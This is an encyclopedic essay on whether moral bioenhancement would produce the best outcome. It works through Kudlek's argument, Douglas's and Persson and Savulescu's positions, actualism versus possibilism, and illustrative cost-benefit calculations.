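# When moral enhancement would produce the best outcome: preventing harm from weak moral motivation

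## The claim and the ideas behind it

Moral enhancement is any intervention meant to make people morally better, in their motives, their judgement or their conduct. Parents, teachers and lawmakers have always attempted it through upbringing, education, therapy and the threat of punishment. Since 2008 philosophers have argued about a biomedical version, moral bioenhancement, which would use drugs, brain stimulation or genetic change. The usual examples are drugs that might reduce aggression or increase empathy. Much of the argument has been about whether such interventions would be wrong, for instance because they would take away a person's freedom to choose badly. A separate question is whether using them would do more good than anything else a society could do instead.

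In *On the uneasy alliance between moral bioenhancement and utilitarianism*, the philosopher Karolina Kudlek (2021) argues that moral bioenhancement could be "optimific", meaning that it would produce the best outcome, to the extent that it is our best way of urgently preventing the harm caused by weak moral motivation and immoral behaviour. She places important limits on this endorsement because stronger moral feelings might encourage gut reactions at the expense of careful reasoning, deepen people's attachment to their own group, or lead them to put fairness ahead of the general good.

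The words "as far as" are crucial because they make the conclusion conditional, even though Kudlek gave reasons for thinking that the familiar alternatives would do no better. The conclusion also assumes that the interventions are feasible and work as intended. One can accept all of the reasoning and still doubt that any existing drug deserves a place in public policy.

### What "optimific" means

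In *The Right and the Good*, the moral philosopher W. D. Ross (1930) used "optimific" to mean "productive of the best possible consequences". He used "bonific" for an act that produces good, whether or not another act would have produced more. Kudlek uses "optimific" in two ways. Early in the paper, an optimific enhancement is one whose benefits outweigh its costs, which is closer to Ross's "bonific". The main argument relies on a comparative definition, under which an action is optimific if its outcome is at least as good as that of every relevant alternative, so two policies that tie for best are both optimific. Utilitarians rank outcomes by the well-being they contain.

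This comparison needs an option set, which is the full list of policies, including combinations of them and doing nothing. In an invented example, a city can afford only one programme. Doing nothing adds no well-being, a drug that makes people more considerate adds 100 units after all costs, and a schools programme adds 140. The drug is effective because it changes the people who take it in the intended way, and beneficial because it leaves the city better off than doing nothing would. It is not optimific, because the schools programme was available and would have added more well-being. If the schools programme added only 90 units, the same drug would be optimific.

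An intervention can be effective without being beneficial. A pill that reliably made people more generous would be effective even if swindlers took most of the money they gave. A benefit must also go to someone, who may not be the person enhanced. Zohny (2018), in *Moral enhancement and the good life*, considers interventions that improve a person's motives but lower their well-being. A utilitarian counts that loss in full and weighs it against other people's gains.

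Whether a policy is optimific is a separate question from whether it is permissible, meaning that carrying it out would not be wrong. Ross discussed the optimific in order to deny that the right act is always the one with the best results. In his example, keeping a promise to A would produce 1,000 units of good, while breaking it would produce 1,001 units for B, who had been promised nothing. Breaking the promise would be optimific, but Ross thought that only a much larger difference could justify it. A utilitarian may reply that these totals leave out the effects on general trust, which keeping a promise strengthens and breaking one weakens. Ross's answer was to increase the good done to B until it slightly more than makes up for both effects. The utilitarian must then recommend breaking the promise, and Ross expected most people, on reflection, to disagree.

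His case rests on that shared conviction, so it will not persuade anyone who lacks it. Non-utilitarians can accept that a policy would produce the best outcome and still question whether anyone may carry it out. Kudlek points out that if moral bioenhancement would produce the best outcome, utilitarians would have to regard it as required, even if the people enhanced lost some of their freedom.

Ross also recognized that nobody can prove conclusively that an act was optimific, because nobody can trace its consequences into an endless future. Kudlek's more modest standard is met if people could reasonably expect the policy to do at least as well as the alternatives.

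### Motive, judgement and behaviour

In their encyclopaedia entry *Moral enhancement*, Forsberg and Douglas describe any moral enhancement by its target (the feature of the person it would alter), its metric (the respect in which the person should improve) and its means. They add that one must be able to expect the intervention to succeed. Leaving that condition out is useful when the evidence is disputed, because a drug can then count as a moral enhancement based on its purpose, even if it doesn't work.

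Moral enhancement could target a person's motives, judgement or behaviour, and improving one need not improve the others. A woman who comes to care more about the strangers who need blood has better motives, but she may be too anaemic to donate. If she used to think that donors were merely being kind, and now rightly concludes that healthy people ought to share the burden, her judgement has improved. If she donates more often because a clinic has opened beside her office, only her behaviour has improved. In a later review of the field, *Towards a systematic evaluation of moral bioenhancement*, Kudlek (2022) found no agreement on what it means to enhance someone morally.

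Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, the best-known advocates of moral bioenhancement, define moral enhancement narrowly. In *The Duty to be Morally Enhanced* (2017), they count an intervention only if it strengthens a person's disposition to try to do what he or she thinks right, for its own sake. Learning to swim makes it easier to rescue the drowning, but neither that skill nor the fear of punishment makes anyone morally better. Persson and Savulescu trace the disposition to two attitudes, altruism (wanting things to go well for others for their own sake) and a sense of justice. Kudlek's claim uses "moral motivation" in this sense. The restriction matters less to a utilitarian, because a fine that stops a factory owner from poisoning a river protects the river as much as a change in the owner's motives would.

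Weak moral motivation is a faint drive to do what one already judges right. A commuter finds a wallet on a train, thinks she ought to hand it in, and leaves it on the seat because she hardly cares about the owner's trouble. Moral ignorance is a fault of judgement, as when an employer pays his cleaner an unfair wage and sincerely sees nothing wrong in it. In weakness of will, a person both knows and cares but gives way at the moment of choice, like a father who has sworn never to read messages at the wheel and picks up his phone in slow traffic. Malice is a wish to do harm rather than a lack of motivation, as when a man scratches his neighbour's car because he wants the neighbour to suffer.

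Writers often treat the commuter and the father as the same kind of case. Kudlek, for example, describes moral bioenhancement as mainly a way of getting people to act on moral knowledge they already have, and equates this with overcoming weakness of will. But the remedies may differ. More altruism could help the commuter, whereas the father already has plenty and needs self-control, or a phone that locks while the car is moving. The employer could become far more eager to do right and still think the wage he pays is fair. Persson and Savulescu partly account for such cases by recognising a wider sense of moral bioenhancement, which includes weakening greed, envy or wrath where these desires obstruct altruism and justice. Kudlek's formula is wider still, since any of the four people just described can engage in "immoral behaviour".

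### Direct and indirect utilitarianism

Utilitarians hold that what is right depends on well-being, with everyone's well-being counting equally. Direct utilitarians judge an act by whether it produces the most well-being itself, while indirect utilitarians judge it by whether it follows the rules or motives whose general adoption produces the most. Kudlek gives the example of a lie that would make a friend feel better. A direct utilitarian must tell the lie if that does the most good, but an indirect utilitarian may keep to a rule against lying because lying does not increase well-being overall.

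The disagreement matters because moral bioenhancement alters lasting dispositions, which will lead to many acts, good and bad. Persson and Savulescu's version would strengthen parts of common-sense morality, the widely shared attitudes about things like loyalty, desert and rights that people hold without any theory. Kudlek quotes their suggestion that these attitudes may be so deeply embedded in human nature that people do the most good by living according to a somewhat revised form of them. This is indirect utilitarian reasoning, and Kudlek concluded that indirect utilitarians may have good reason to support the policy, whereas direct utilitarians probably will not.

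### How the debate arose

*The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* (Specker, Focquaert and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 85 publications and dated the debate to two papers in a 2008 special issue of the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*. One was Thomas Douglas's *Moral Enhancement*, which argued against what Douglas named the Bioconservative Thesis, the view that biomedical enhancement would be morally impermissible even if it were possible and legal. Opponents of enhancement often argued that people who made themselves cleverer or stronger would put everyone else at a disadvantage. Douglas looked for an enhancement that avoids this objection, and better motives seemed to qualify because they tend to benefit other people.

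Douglas counted a change that a person makes in herself as a moral enhancement if it can reasonably be expected to give her morally better motives, on the whole, than she would otherwise have had. Because philosophers disagree about which motives are good, he concentrated on what he called counter-moral emotions, such as a strong aversion to certain racial groups or an impulse towards violent aggression. These are plainly bad motives in many situations, and they also interfere with good ones, whether one thinks goodness lies in sympathy or in sound reasoning.

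He then imagined a man called Smith, who can take a pill that will probably improve his motives by weakening such emotions. Without it, Smith will have at least some bad motives. The pill has no side effects, and if Smith takes it, he does so freely and for the best possible reasons. Douglas argued that Smith has a moral reason to take it, just as he would have a reason to work on the same emotions through reflection and effort. He also considered reasons Smith might have to refuse. One is that the pill is unnatural, but if "unnatural" means involving deliberate human action, self-education is unnatural too. Another is that the pill would reduce his freedom, but Douglas thought that weakening an unreasoned aversion would be more likely to free Smith to act on his good motives than to confine him.

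The objection most relevant to outcomes is that good people invite others to exploit them. Douglas illustrated it with two fishermen, Jack and Jim, who agree to limit their catch. Jim cares only about his own payoff and can tell whether Jack is the sort who keeps agreements. If Jack is the sort who overfishes, Jim gets 5 by respecting his quota and 1 by overfishing, so he respects it. If Jack is the sort who keeps agreements, Jim gets 10 by respecting his quota and 11 by overfishing, so Jack's better motives lead Jim to cheat.

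With other payoffs the effect reverses, and one person's good motives lead another to act well. Sam, who is as self-interested as Jim, fishes alongside Sally. If she overfishes, he gets 1 for restraint and 5 for overfishing; if she keeps to the plan, he gets 10 for restraint and 9 for overfishing. Douglas inferred that Smith's enhancement was unlikely to increase free-riding on balance. The examples show that both effects are possible, but not how often each occurs. That hardly weakens the case for letting Smith take his pill, but anyone who claimed that a whole population of Smiths would produce the best outcome would need that information.

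Douglas concluded only that it would probably be permissible for Smith to take the pill. He said explicitly that Smith is choosing between the pill and no pill, and he left self-education out of the comparison.

Persson and Savulescu wrote the other 2008 paper, which came closer to claiming that moral enhancement is necessary. They argued that human moral psychology evolved for life in small groups and leaves people unfit to handle technologies that could cause "ultimate harm", an event that makes worthwhile life on Earth impossible for ever. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, Persson and Savulescu (2011) restated the argument in reply to the philosopher John Harris, who feared for the freedom to do wrong. They adopted the name "moral bioenhancement" for the biomedical route and judged that moral education alone would probably not be enough. Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, remarked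 that their original paper had not highlighted the difference between ensuring that people become more moral and merely making them more motivated to be so.

By 2017 Persson and Savulescu were describing their proposal as "cautious". They accepted that people might misuse the techniques, that education and legal reform would still be needed, and that scientists might never find a safe and effective method. They argued only that the possibility should be explored, because the need is so great.

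Kudlek found a tacit assumption throughout the debate that moral enhancements would produce the best outcome, but an enhancement can be permissible or urgently needed without doing so. In the 2021 paper, she asked whether utilitarians, the people most likely to welcome such a policy, should accept it. She compared moral bioenhancement with three alternatives: leaving things as they are, relying on traditional means, and cognitive enhancement, which would improve people's knowledge and reasoning. The first half of the claim depends on her judgement that none of the three was likely to do better.

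## From "best available means" to "best outcome"

Even if moral bioenhancement would prevent more harm than any of these alternatives, it might not produce the best outcome, because the best means to one end can be a bad policy overall. A speed limit of 10 kilometres an hour would probably prevent more road deaths than any other traffic law, but ambulances would arrive too late and deliveries would take all day. Kudlek treats the best means and the best outcome as equivalent when she calls moral bioenhancement "our best bet (optimific)" for dealing with pressing problems.

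### The missing premises

Written out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Weak moral motivation and immoral behaviour cause great harm, and preventing it is urgent.
2. Moral bioenhancement would prevent more of this harm than any alternative.
3. When one adds up everything else, including side effects, costs and unrelated benefits, no alternative does better than moral bioenhancement.
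4. The alternatives in question are all the available policies, including combinations and doing nothing.
5. Therefore, moral bioenhancement would produce an outcome at least as good as that of any available alternative.

Kudlek's formula contains only the first two premises, which concern one kind of harm. The outcome of a policy includes all its effects on people's well-being, so both premises could be true and the conclusion false. Adding the other two premises makes the argument valid.

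The third premise is almost certainly false. Doing nothing is one of the alternatives, and it has no price or side effects, so any drug that costs money does worse in this respect. One could instead claim that no alternative has other advantages large enough to outweigh the extra harm it would leave unprevented. That is more plausible, but it restates the conclusion. Anyone who asserts it must already have compared the full outcomes, and no longer needs to mention which policy prevents the most harm.

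Kudlek may have meant "best" in this broader sense, since she also says that the right action must have the greatest balance of benefits over costs. But most of her comparison is about whether each alternative to moral enhancement would be enough. She argues that traditional means work too slowly and that cognitive enhancement is unlikely to succeed on its own. An option that isn't enough may still prevent more harm than any other. Her remark that people could abuse cognitive enhancement more easily is more relevant to which option is best, because it considers the harm each policy might cause as well as the harm it might prevent.

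Persson and Savulescu rely on the more careful principle that anyone who ought to achieve an end ought to use suitable means to it, unless those means are unsafe, too costly or otherwise objectionable. This principle allows for side effects and expense, but it doesn't determine which of two suitable remedies is better.

### Adding up costs and benefits

A rough formula brings these considerations together:

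net benefit = H × m × r × e − S − C

H is the expected harm without intervention, and m is the share of it that stronger moral motivation would avert. The reach, r, is the share of that preventable harm that comes from people who receive the intervention, and e is the proportion by which the intervention reduces the preventable harm from those people. S is the harm the policy itself causes, and C is the cost of its resources. H, S and C are all in units of well-being.

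S includes headaches and nausea, but it would also include harm to outsiders if stronger altruism led people to favour their own group, as Kudlek fears.

In an invented example, H is 1,000 units, and stronger moral motivation would avert 30% of it, or 300 units. People who receive a drug account for half of those 300 units, and the drug reduces their half by a fifth, so it averts 30 units. It also causes 12 units of harm and costs 8, which leaves a net benefit of 10. Better street lighting averts only 22 units, but it costs 5 and harms nobody, so its net benefit is 17 and it is the better policy, even though the drug prevents more harm.

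With the other figures unchanged, the drug is better than doing nothing if its effectiveness, e, is above about 0.13, but e must be above about 0.25 for the drug to be better than the lighting. A trial that found a reduction of 0.2 would therefore show that the drug was worth having, but not that it was the best choice. Because the first four terms are multiplied together, a low value for any one of them reduces the whole benefit, while the side effects and costs may stay the same.

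The drug compares better with the lighting when H is larger. If the harm were ten times greater, and each policy averted ten times as much for the same cost and side effects, the drug would have a net benefit of 280 and the lighting 215. The drug would then be the better policy as well as the best means, which helps to explain why advocates talk so much about catastrophes.

### Using both policies

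A government could also both hand out the drug and install the lights. Fabiano (2020), in *Technological moral enhancement or traditional moral progress*, recommends a combination of this kind. He was replying to the philosophers Buchanan and Powell, who argue that culture can reshape our evolved morality and that biomedical enhancement is unlikely to be a very effective way of improving it. Persson and Savulescu, the best-known advocates of moral bioenhancement, also cautiously propose a combination rather than the drug alone.

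The value of a combination depends on how its parts affect each other. Street lighting might deter some of the assaults that the drug would have prevented, so the drug would prevent fewer assaults than it would alone. Fabiano argues that moral enhancement would instead help other solutions work, because it would make people more willing to cooperate on them. For example, a larger world grain reserve would help people survive a nuclear war or a huge volcanic eruption, but countries would have to share the cost of preparing for an unlikely disaster.

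| Policy | Harm averted | Harm caused | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drug alone | 30 | 12 | 8 | 10 |
| Lighting alone | 22 | 0 | 5 | 17 |
| Both, if the drug still averts 24 | 46 | 12 | 13 | 21 |
| Both, if the drug averts only 15 | 37 | 12 | 13 | 12 |

If the drug still averts 24 units after the lights are installed, the combination is the best policy in the table. If it averts only 15, the government should install the lights without the drug. The threshold is 20 units because the drug's financial cost and side effects together total 20 units.

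Fabiano gives no estimate of this additional benefit. He argues that nobody can be sure traditional moral progress will be enough, and that the dangers are too severe to dismiss a possible remedy. That is a good reason to investigate moral enhancement, but in the example, doubts about whether the lighting will be enough do not show that the drug is worth another 20 units.

The comparison should also include policies unrelated to immoral behaviour. If the government had enough staff for only one programme, and a vaccination campaign had a net benefit of 25, the campaign would produce a better outcome than any policy in the table.

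### Research, offers and compulsion

All these figures are forecasts and could be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) distinguishes objective obligations, which depend on all the relevant facts, including ones the person doesn't know, from subjective obligations, which depend on the person's beliefs or evidence. A utilitarian can judge policies by either standard. Kudlek asks what people could reasonably expect, which is closer to the subjective standard.

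Suppose the drug's 20% reduction is an average of two equally likely possibilities. Either the drug reduces the harm by 40%, averting 60 units for a net benefit of 40, or it does nothing, for a net loss of 20. Its expected net benefit is still 10, so a government that had to choose between the drug and the lighting should install the lights. If the drug would have worked, the government missed the better outcome even though it chose sensibly.

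The government could also pay for a trial first. If a trial costs 2 units and reveals whether the drug works, the government can use the drug if it does and install the lights if it doesn't. The expected net benefit is half of 40 plus half of 17, minus 2, or 26.5, which is higher than for either policy without a trial. Even if the drug had only a one in ten chance of working, the trial would be slightly better than going straight to the lights, at 17.3 against 17. Handing out the drug untested would then have an expected net loss of 14.

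The case for researching a drug can be strong even when the case for using it is very weak. Persson and Savulescu rely on this difference when they argue that we have a duty to try to develop biomedical means of moral enhancement, but a duty to apply them to ourselves only if they turn out to be safe and effective.

The argument for research holds only if waiting does not do too much harm and officials act on the results. Persson and Savulescu accept that it may take decades to discover effective methods, which weakens the complaint that traditional means are too slow. A government cannot hand out a drug that nobody has invented, but it can pay for research and install street lights in the meantime. If officials would hand out the drug whatever the trial found, the trial would waste 2 units. Persson and Savulescu accept a broader version of this danger, the risk of misuse, which they call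 the "bootstrapping" problem because morally imperfect people would have to manage the enhancement.

Offering a drug and requiring people to take it are also separate policies. If volunteers account for only a tenth of the preventable harm, the drug averts 6 units instead of 30. Compulsion might raise the reach from 0.5 to 0.9 and avert another 24 units. It would then improve on the original programme if the added harm from enforcement, resistance and side effects were less than 24 units, but it would beat the lighting only if that harm were less than 17. Persson and Savulescu think that imposing moral bioenhancement without consent could be justifiable, especially for children, on whom they expect it to work best, but a calculation for volunteers would not support that policy.

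### Could people simply behave better?

Behaving better without a drug seems to be a much better option than taking one. In the example, stronger moral motivation throughout the population would avert 300 units of harm. If people could act that well without side effects or expense, no intervention would ever produce the best outcome.

The political philosopher David Estlund argues in *Precis of Utopophobia* (2020) that people may be able to behave better even if they are too selfish ever to do so. He could easily dance like a chicken during a lecture, for example, although he never will. He also imagines a man called Bill who dumps his rubbish because he is too selfish to bring himself to stop. Bill is able to take it to the kerb, so his selfishness does not excuse him. Estlund argues that if everyone were like Bill, that would not excuse any of them either.

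Philosophers have argued about a smaller version of this puzzle since the 1970s. The best-known example is Professor Procrastinate, which Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter popularized in a 1986 paper. In one version, a graduate student asks the professor to comment on a paper before a job talk. If she agrees and writes the comments, the student will get a first-rate job. If she declines, the student will ask someone else and get a second-rate job. But if she agrees, she will keep putting the task off, even though nothing prevents her from doing it, and the student will get no job.

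Actualists, including Jackson and Pargetter, say that she should decline, because what would actually happen if she declined is better than what would happen if she agreed. Possibilists say that she should agree, because agreeing is part of the best course of action open to her. Both sides accept that she could write the comments but wouldn't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they disagree about which of the things she can do count as relevant options.

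A person considering enhancing herself faces the same problem. A landlord, for example, might know that she ought to repair her tenants' heating before winter but not care enough to do it. A pill would make her care, but it would also cause a week of nausea. The repair would produce 10 units of well-being and the nausea would take away 3. If she takes the pill, she will make the repair, for a total of 7. Otherwise she will leave the heating broken, for a total of 0, even though she could arrange the repair without the pill and produce the full 10. An actualist would tell her to take the pill, while a possibilist would tell her to refuse it and repair the heating anyway, because the pill is not optimific on the possibilist's view.

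Timmerman and Swenson (2019), in *How to Be an Actualist and Blame People*, describe a very similar choice, with moral philosophy in place of the pill. Lazy Larry has $500, which could save three lives if he donates it tomorrow. He believes he will donate it only if he spends the evening reading Peter Singer's essays. Larry hates philosophy and would rather play video games, which would also give his opponents a little pleasure. Since he could donate without reading the essays, the best thing he can do is play games tonight and donate tomorrow. Possibilism therefore implies that he should play games, even though he expects to keep the money if he does. Timmerman and Swenson find it obvious that Larry deserves blame for playing games in this situation.

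Actualism has uncomfortable results too. In another of their cases, Tammy has caught a stray cat. If she lets it go, she will catch it again later and torture it for ten minutes. If she tortures it for five minutes now, she will leave it alone afterwards. Actualists must say that she ought to torture the cat for five minutes, even though she could choose never to torture it. Critics object that this lets people escape their obligations by having a bad character. Travis Timmerman and Yishai Cohen's *Moral Obligations* responds to the conflict by recognizing two moral "oughts". We could then say both that Tammy ought to leave the cat alone and that, given what she is like, five minutes of torture is better than ten.

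The landlord's pill is easier to defend than Tammy's five minutes, because only the landlord suffers for it. Many actualists would also say that if a firm decision tonight would ensure that she makes the repair tomorrow, she has enough control to do it without the pill, and should. They would recommend the pill only if her good intentions would fade by morning. Possibilists can agree that a friend who knows her well should advise her to take it, but they would deny that she is obliged to follow the advice. The dispute affects whether the pill is optimific for her, but it may make little difference to what anyone should tell her.

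For a government, even that disagreement mostly disappears. Woodard explains in *What's wrong with possibilism* that when possibilists assess what a person should do, they consider how well that person could act later. For other people's later choices, they consider what those people would do, as actualists do. Woodard regards this difference as a weakness of possibilism, but it means that a health minister of either persuasion must predict how citizens will behave. The minister cannot choose for citizens to behave better and avert the 300 units.

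The citizens may still be doing something wrong. Estlund describes two doctors, Slice and Patch, whose patient will die without an operation. Slice would have to make the incision and Patch would have to stitch it up, but each is going golfing whatever the other does. Slice shouldn't cut, since nobody will close the wound, and Patch has nothing to stitch. Estlund concludes that the two doctors together ought to treat the patient, although neither has an obligation to act alone. He calls this a "plural requirement". "Everyone should behave better" could be a requirement of the same kind, in which case it would be a fair criticism of a society but wouldn't be useful as a policy.

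The puzzle can still arise over the government's own later conduct. Suppose it could run the combined policy, with a net benefit of 21, but would let the street lights fail once it had launched the drug. It would then get a net benefit of 10 from the drug alone, when the lighting alone would have given it 17. An actualist would advise it to provide only the lighting, while a possibilist would advise it to launch the drug and maintain the lights. In practice, different officials will often make the later decision, and then both sides have to ask what those officials would do.

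A related question is what a policy should be compared with. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), a blog post, quotes Jackson and Pargetter's view that this depends on what one is asking. To find out whether someone ought to do a particular thing, they compare it only with what she would do instead. To find out what she ought to do, they compare all the specific actions open to her. If a government would do nothing after rejecting the drug, then by the first comparison it ought to accept the drug, because 10 is better than 0. By the second, it ought to install the lights. The blog post dismisses the choice between these questions as merely verbal, since everyone agrees on how the outcomes rank. But calling a policy "optimific" requires comparing it with all the available options.

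### From optimific to required

Kudlek relies on the utilitarian view that failing to do what is right is wrong to move from "optimific" to "required". But policies can tie for best. If the drug averted exactly 20 units alongside the lighting, the combination would have a net benefit of 17, the same as the lighting alone. Both policies would be optimific, and the government would be free to choose either. To be required, moral bioenhancement would have to do better than every alternative that leaves it out.

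Any requirement would also apply only to the policy that came out best. If that policy is a trial, the government must pay for the trial, but nobody yet has a duty to distribute or take the drug.

By the same reasoning, enhancement can also be wrong. If the drug averts only 15 units alongside the lighting, then lighting alone is the best policy in the table. Handing out the drug instead would still leave people 10 units better off than doing nothing, but a utilitarian who accepts Kudlek's step would have to call it wrong.

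## How much harm comes from weak moral motivation

In the invented example, stronger moral motivation would avert 30% of the harm, but there is no agreed figure for the real world. An estimate requires both the harm expected if nobody intervenes (H) and the share of that harm that stronger moral motivation would prevent (m). Persson and Savulescu have mostly argued that H is enormous. Their critics have mostly argued that m is small, which is compatible with H being enormous.

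### The argument from ultimate harm

For most of our species' existence, people lived in groups small enough for everyone to know everyone else, and their tools affected only their immediate surroundings. Persson and Savulescu infer that human moral psychology suits those conditions and not modern ones. We care a great deal about relatives and friends, and very little about strangers. *Moral Enhancement as a Possible Way Out* (Persson and Savulescu, 2012) adds that we are biased towards the near future and that our sympathy hardly grows with the number of victims. We also feel less responsible for harm we let happen, or for our small part in harm done by a crowd, than for harm we cause on our own.

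Technology has meanwhile given people the power to affect far more people than they care about, and Persson and Savulescu argue that this power is much easier to use for harm than for good. Most drivers could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but few ever get the chance to save as many. A life depends on many conditions, and removing any one of them ends it. Smallpox killed 300 million people in the 20th century, and the World Health Organization needed ten years and access to every country to eradicate it. Someone who released a modified virus in the world's major airports could start an epidemic much faster.

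John Harris found this claim absurd and pointed to people who have saved many lives by stopping an attack. Persson and Savulescu reply that people rarely get the chance to do this but constantly have chances to kill. They seem to be right, but the asymmetry only shows how much harm a badly motivated person could do, and nearly all drivers who pass a crowd have no wish to hit anyone.

The final step in the argument is about how many people could destroy the world. In the middle of the last century, a few states acquired that power. Persson and Savulescu expect that many more people, perhaps millions, will acquire it during this century through biological weapons, nanotechnology, artificial intelligence or cyberterrorism. Even if only a tiny fraction of them wanted to use it, that would still be some people, and they could cause ultimate harm.

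This makes H very large even if the danger is remote. A one in 1,000 chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of eight million lives, not counting people who would have been born later. But m may still be small. Suppose that 100 people each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe this century. The chance that at least one of them does is about 63%. If moral enhancement halved the danger from each person, the overall risk would fall to 39%. With 1,000 such people, however, the risk would be over 99% both before and after. A partial improvement in everyone's motives would therefore help less as more people became able to destroy the world.

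Harris also objected that stupid or incompetent people could cause a disaster as easily as wicked ones. Persson and Savulescu agree, and say that moral enhancement is necessary to remove the danger, but not sufficient. This claim is weaker than it may appear, because a necessary measure may prevent no harm on its own. Locking the front door of a house is necessary to keep burglars out, but it may not prevent any burglaries if the back door stays unlocked.

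Powell and Buchanan dispute the evolutionary premise. They compare hostility towards outsiders to the armour that some water fleas grow only if they detect a predator, and argue that people who grow up in safe and prosperous societies can become much more inclusive without any change to their biology. In *Moral Hard‐Wiring and Moral Enhancement*, Persson and Savulescu (2017) reply that favouritism towards family and friends thrives even in palaces, and that no threat from outsiders explains why people neglect the distant future. Their reply is convincing about those two traits, but it leaves open how much of the harm that hostile groups do to each other would remain if people felt safe.

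Some traits on their list are also not weak moral motivation in the strict sense. Persson and Savulescu call the bias towards the near future "morally relevant" rather than moral, because it makes people neglect their own old age as well as other people's grandchildren. Someone could become much more altruistic and still give little thought to the year 2100. If m covers only stronger altruism and a stronger sense of justice, it must be smaller than the share of harm that the whole list explains.

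### Wrongs that have already happened

Another argument for the premise relies on familiar wrongs instead of forecasts. Foreign governments did little to stop the genocide in Rwanda in 1994. Traffickers still force women and children into prostitution, and people still die of hunger and of diseases that cost little to prevent.

Poverty provides the clearest evidence of weak motivation, because rich countries have long had much of what they need to relieve it. Persson and Savulescu note that only a few of them have reached the United Nations target of giving 0.7% of their national income in aid. They also estimate that most people in affluent countries could save 1,350 lives over a lifetime by donating to the most cost-effective agencies, but that figure is far too high for an ordinary donor. At about $5,000 a life, a common recent estimate for the best charities, saving that many people would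 cost nearly $7 million. Still, someone who could save ten lives and saves none fails to prevent a great deal of harm, and lack of information is usually not the reason.

Rwanda is harder to classify. Propagandists told the killers that their Tutsi neighbours were planning to attack them, and some took part because others threatened them. Greater concern for strangers might have led foreign governments to send troops, but it is much less clear how a stronger drive to do right would have affected a man who believed he was defending his family.

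### Other explanations

A harm can have more than one cause, and fixing any one of them may be enough to prevent all of it. Suppose a child drowns close to a beach because the lifeguard could not be bothered to get up and the council had not provided a rope for passers-by. Either a more motivated lifeguard or a rope would have saved the child. Now suppose the child was too far out to reach without a boat, and there was no boat. A more motivated lifeguard would have made no difference. Critics of moral bioenhancement therefore need to show that most of the world's problems are like the second case, not just that they have other causes.

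Many writers blame institutions for such harm. The standard model is the tragedy of the commons, which *The Tragedy of the Commons* (Persson and Savulescu 2012) treats as a problem of cooperation. In an invented example, 20 herdsmen share a pasture. An extra cow brings its owner 10 units of benefit, but every herdsman, including the owner, loses 1 unit of grass. A selfish herdsman therefore gains 9 units by adding a cow, but if all 20 add one, each gains 10 and loses 20, leaving him 10 units worse off.

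Suppose a herdsman gives each neighbour's loss a weight *w* compared with his own. He will refrain from adding a cow only if 10 − 1 − 19*w* is below zero, so *w* must be above about 0.47. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.4 would make him four times as concerned about his neighbours, but he would still add the cow. A fine of 10 units per cow would stop even the most selfish herdsman. The herdsmen would not need better motives to vote for the fine, because each of them would be 10 units better off if nobody added a cow. Stronger motivation matters more when the people who would have to accept the rule are not the people it would protect, as with aid to poor countries.

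The philosopher Marcelo de Araujo argues in *Redesenhando a natureza humana* (2016) that much of the danger of war comes from the lack of any authority above states that could punish them, rather than from selfishness. He draws on the political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mearsheimer, who hold that each state must therefore look after its own security. Two governments that want only to be safe may both build up their weapons because neither can be sure of the other's intentions. By contrast, violence within countries fell after states took over the right to use force, although human nature had hardly changed.

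In January 1995, Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian weather rocket for a missile that would hit Moscow in about five minutes. President Boris Yeltsin had the briefcase for ordering a nuclear strike open in front of him before the Russians realized the rocket was heading away. Araujo argues that even a morally enhanced Yeltsin might have ordered an attack under such pressure. Better motives would not have improved the radar or given him more time, but they might have made him more willing to wait, because retaliation would have killed millions of people without saving Moscow. Araujo favours a world state, and accepts that moral enhancement could help create the conditions for one.

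False beliefs can turn good motives into harmful acts. A mother who thinks the measles vaccine causes autism may refuse it because she loves her son. If she loved him more, she might spend longer checking the evidence, but she might also refuse more firmly. She needs a reliable source that she trusts. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, Buchanan and Powell recommend putting more effort into how societies spread knowledge and correct biases.

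Moral conviction can also directly cause violence. The social scientists Fiske and Rai (2014) argue in *The prevailing wisdom* that most violence is morally motivated, meaning that the attacker feels it is the right thing to do. Their book, *Virtuous Violence*, applies this to the heroes of the *Iliad*, parents who smack their children and many modern murderers. Quartz's *Most violence in the world is motivated by personal morality* adds drill sergeants who humiliate recruits to teach them obedience, and members of Islamic State who consider terrorism a duty. In *How Could They?*, Rai argues that prison and lessons in self-control do not address this motive, and that "violence must be made immoral" in the eyes of those who commit it.

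If this is correct, m could be low or even negative for violent crime. Imagine 100 assaults in a town, 40 by people who knew they were doing wrong and 60 by people who thought their victims deserved it. Suppose stronger motivation prevents half of the first kind but increases the second kind by 10%. It then prevents 20 assaults and causes 6, so m is 14%. If it increased the second kind by 40%, there would be 4 more assaults than before.

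The share of the world's violence that is morally motivated is unknown. A pattern in the cases researchers have studied does not establish it, and attackers have an obvious reason to present themselves as justified. Fiske and Rai also accept that people usually have several motives at once, some of which hold them back. More sympathy for the victim could strengthen the restraining motives, but a stronger desire to give people what they deserve could make matters worse.

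Persson and Savulescu respond to such objections by arguing that moral bioenhancement would probably be one indispensable part of a wider programme, and that it is too early to rank the parts. They also think institutions depend on motives, because voters in a democracy must first elect politicians who will create those institutions. But calling moral bioenhancement indispensable assumes that education and institutional reform would fail without it, which has to be shown separately for each problem.

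### Climate change

Climate change looks like an ideal example of weak moral motivation. Ingmar Persson argues in *Climate Change* that people can reasonably agree that they should cut carbon dioxide emissions significantly, but that too few act on it. He quotes the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, who says that "a psychologist could barely dream up a better scenario for paralysis." The victims are mostly strangers, many not yet born, and the harm comes from routine activities such as driving to work.

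Better motives would achieve little if they only led people to make private sacrifices. In the 2010s the world emitted about 36 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and the average person in one of the highest-emitting countries accounted for 16 or 17 tonnes, about one two-billionth of the total. Some philosophers conclude that no individual does wrong by failing to cut back. Broome (2013) disagrees, arguing that each person's emissions harm others unjustly and that people can avoid this injustice by offsetting their emissions.

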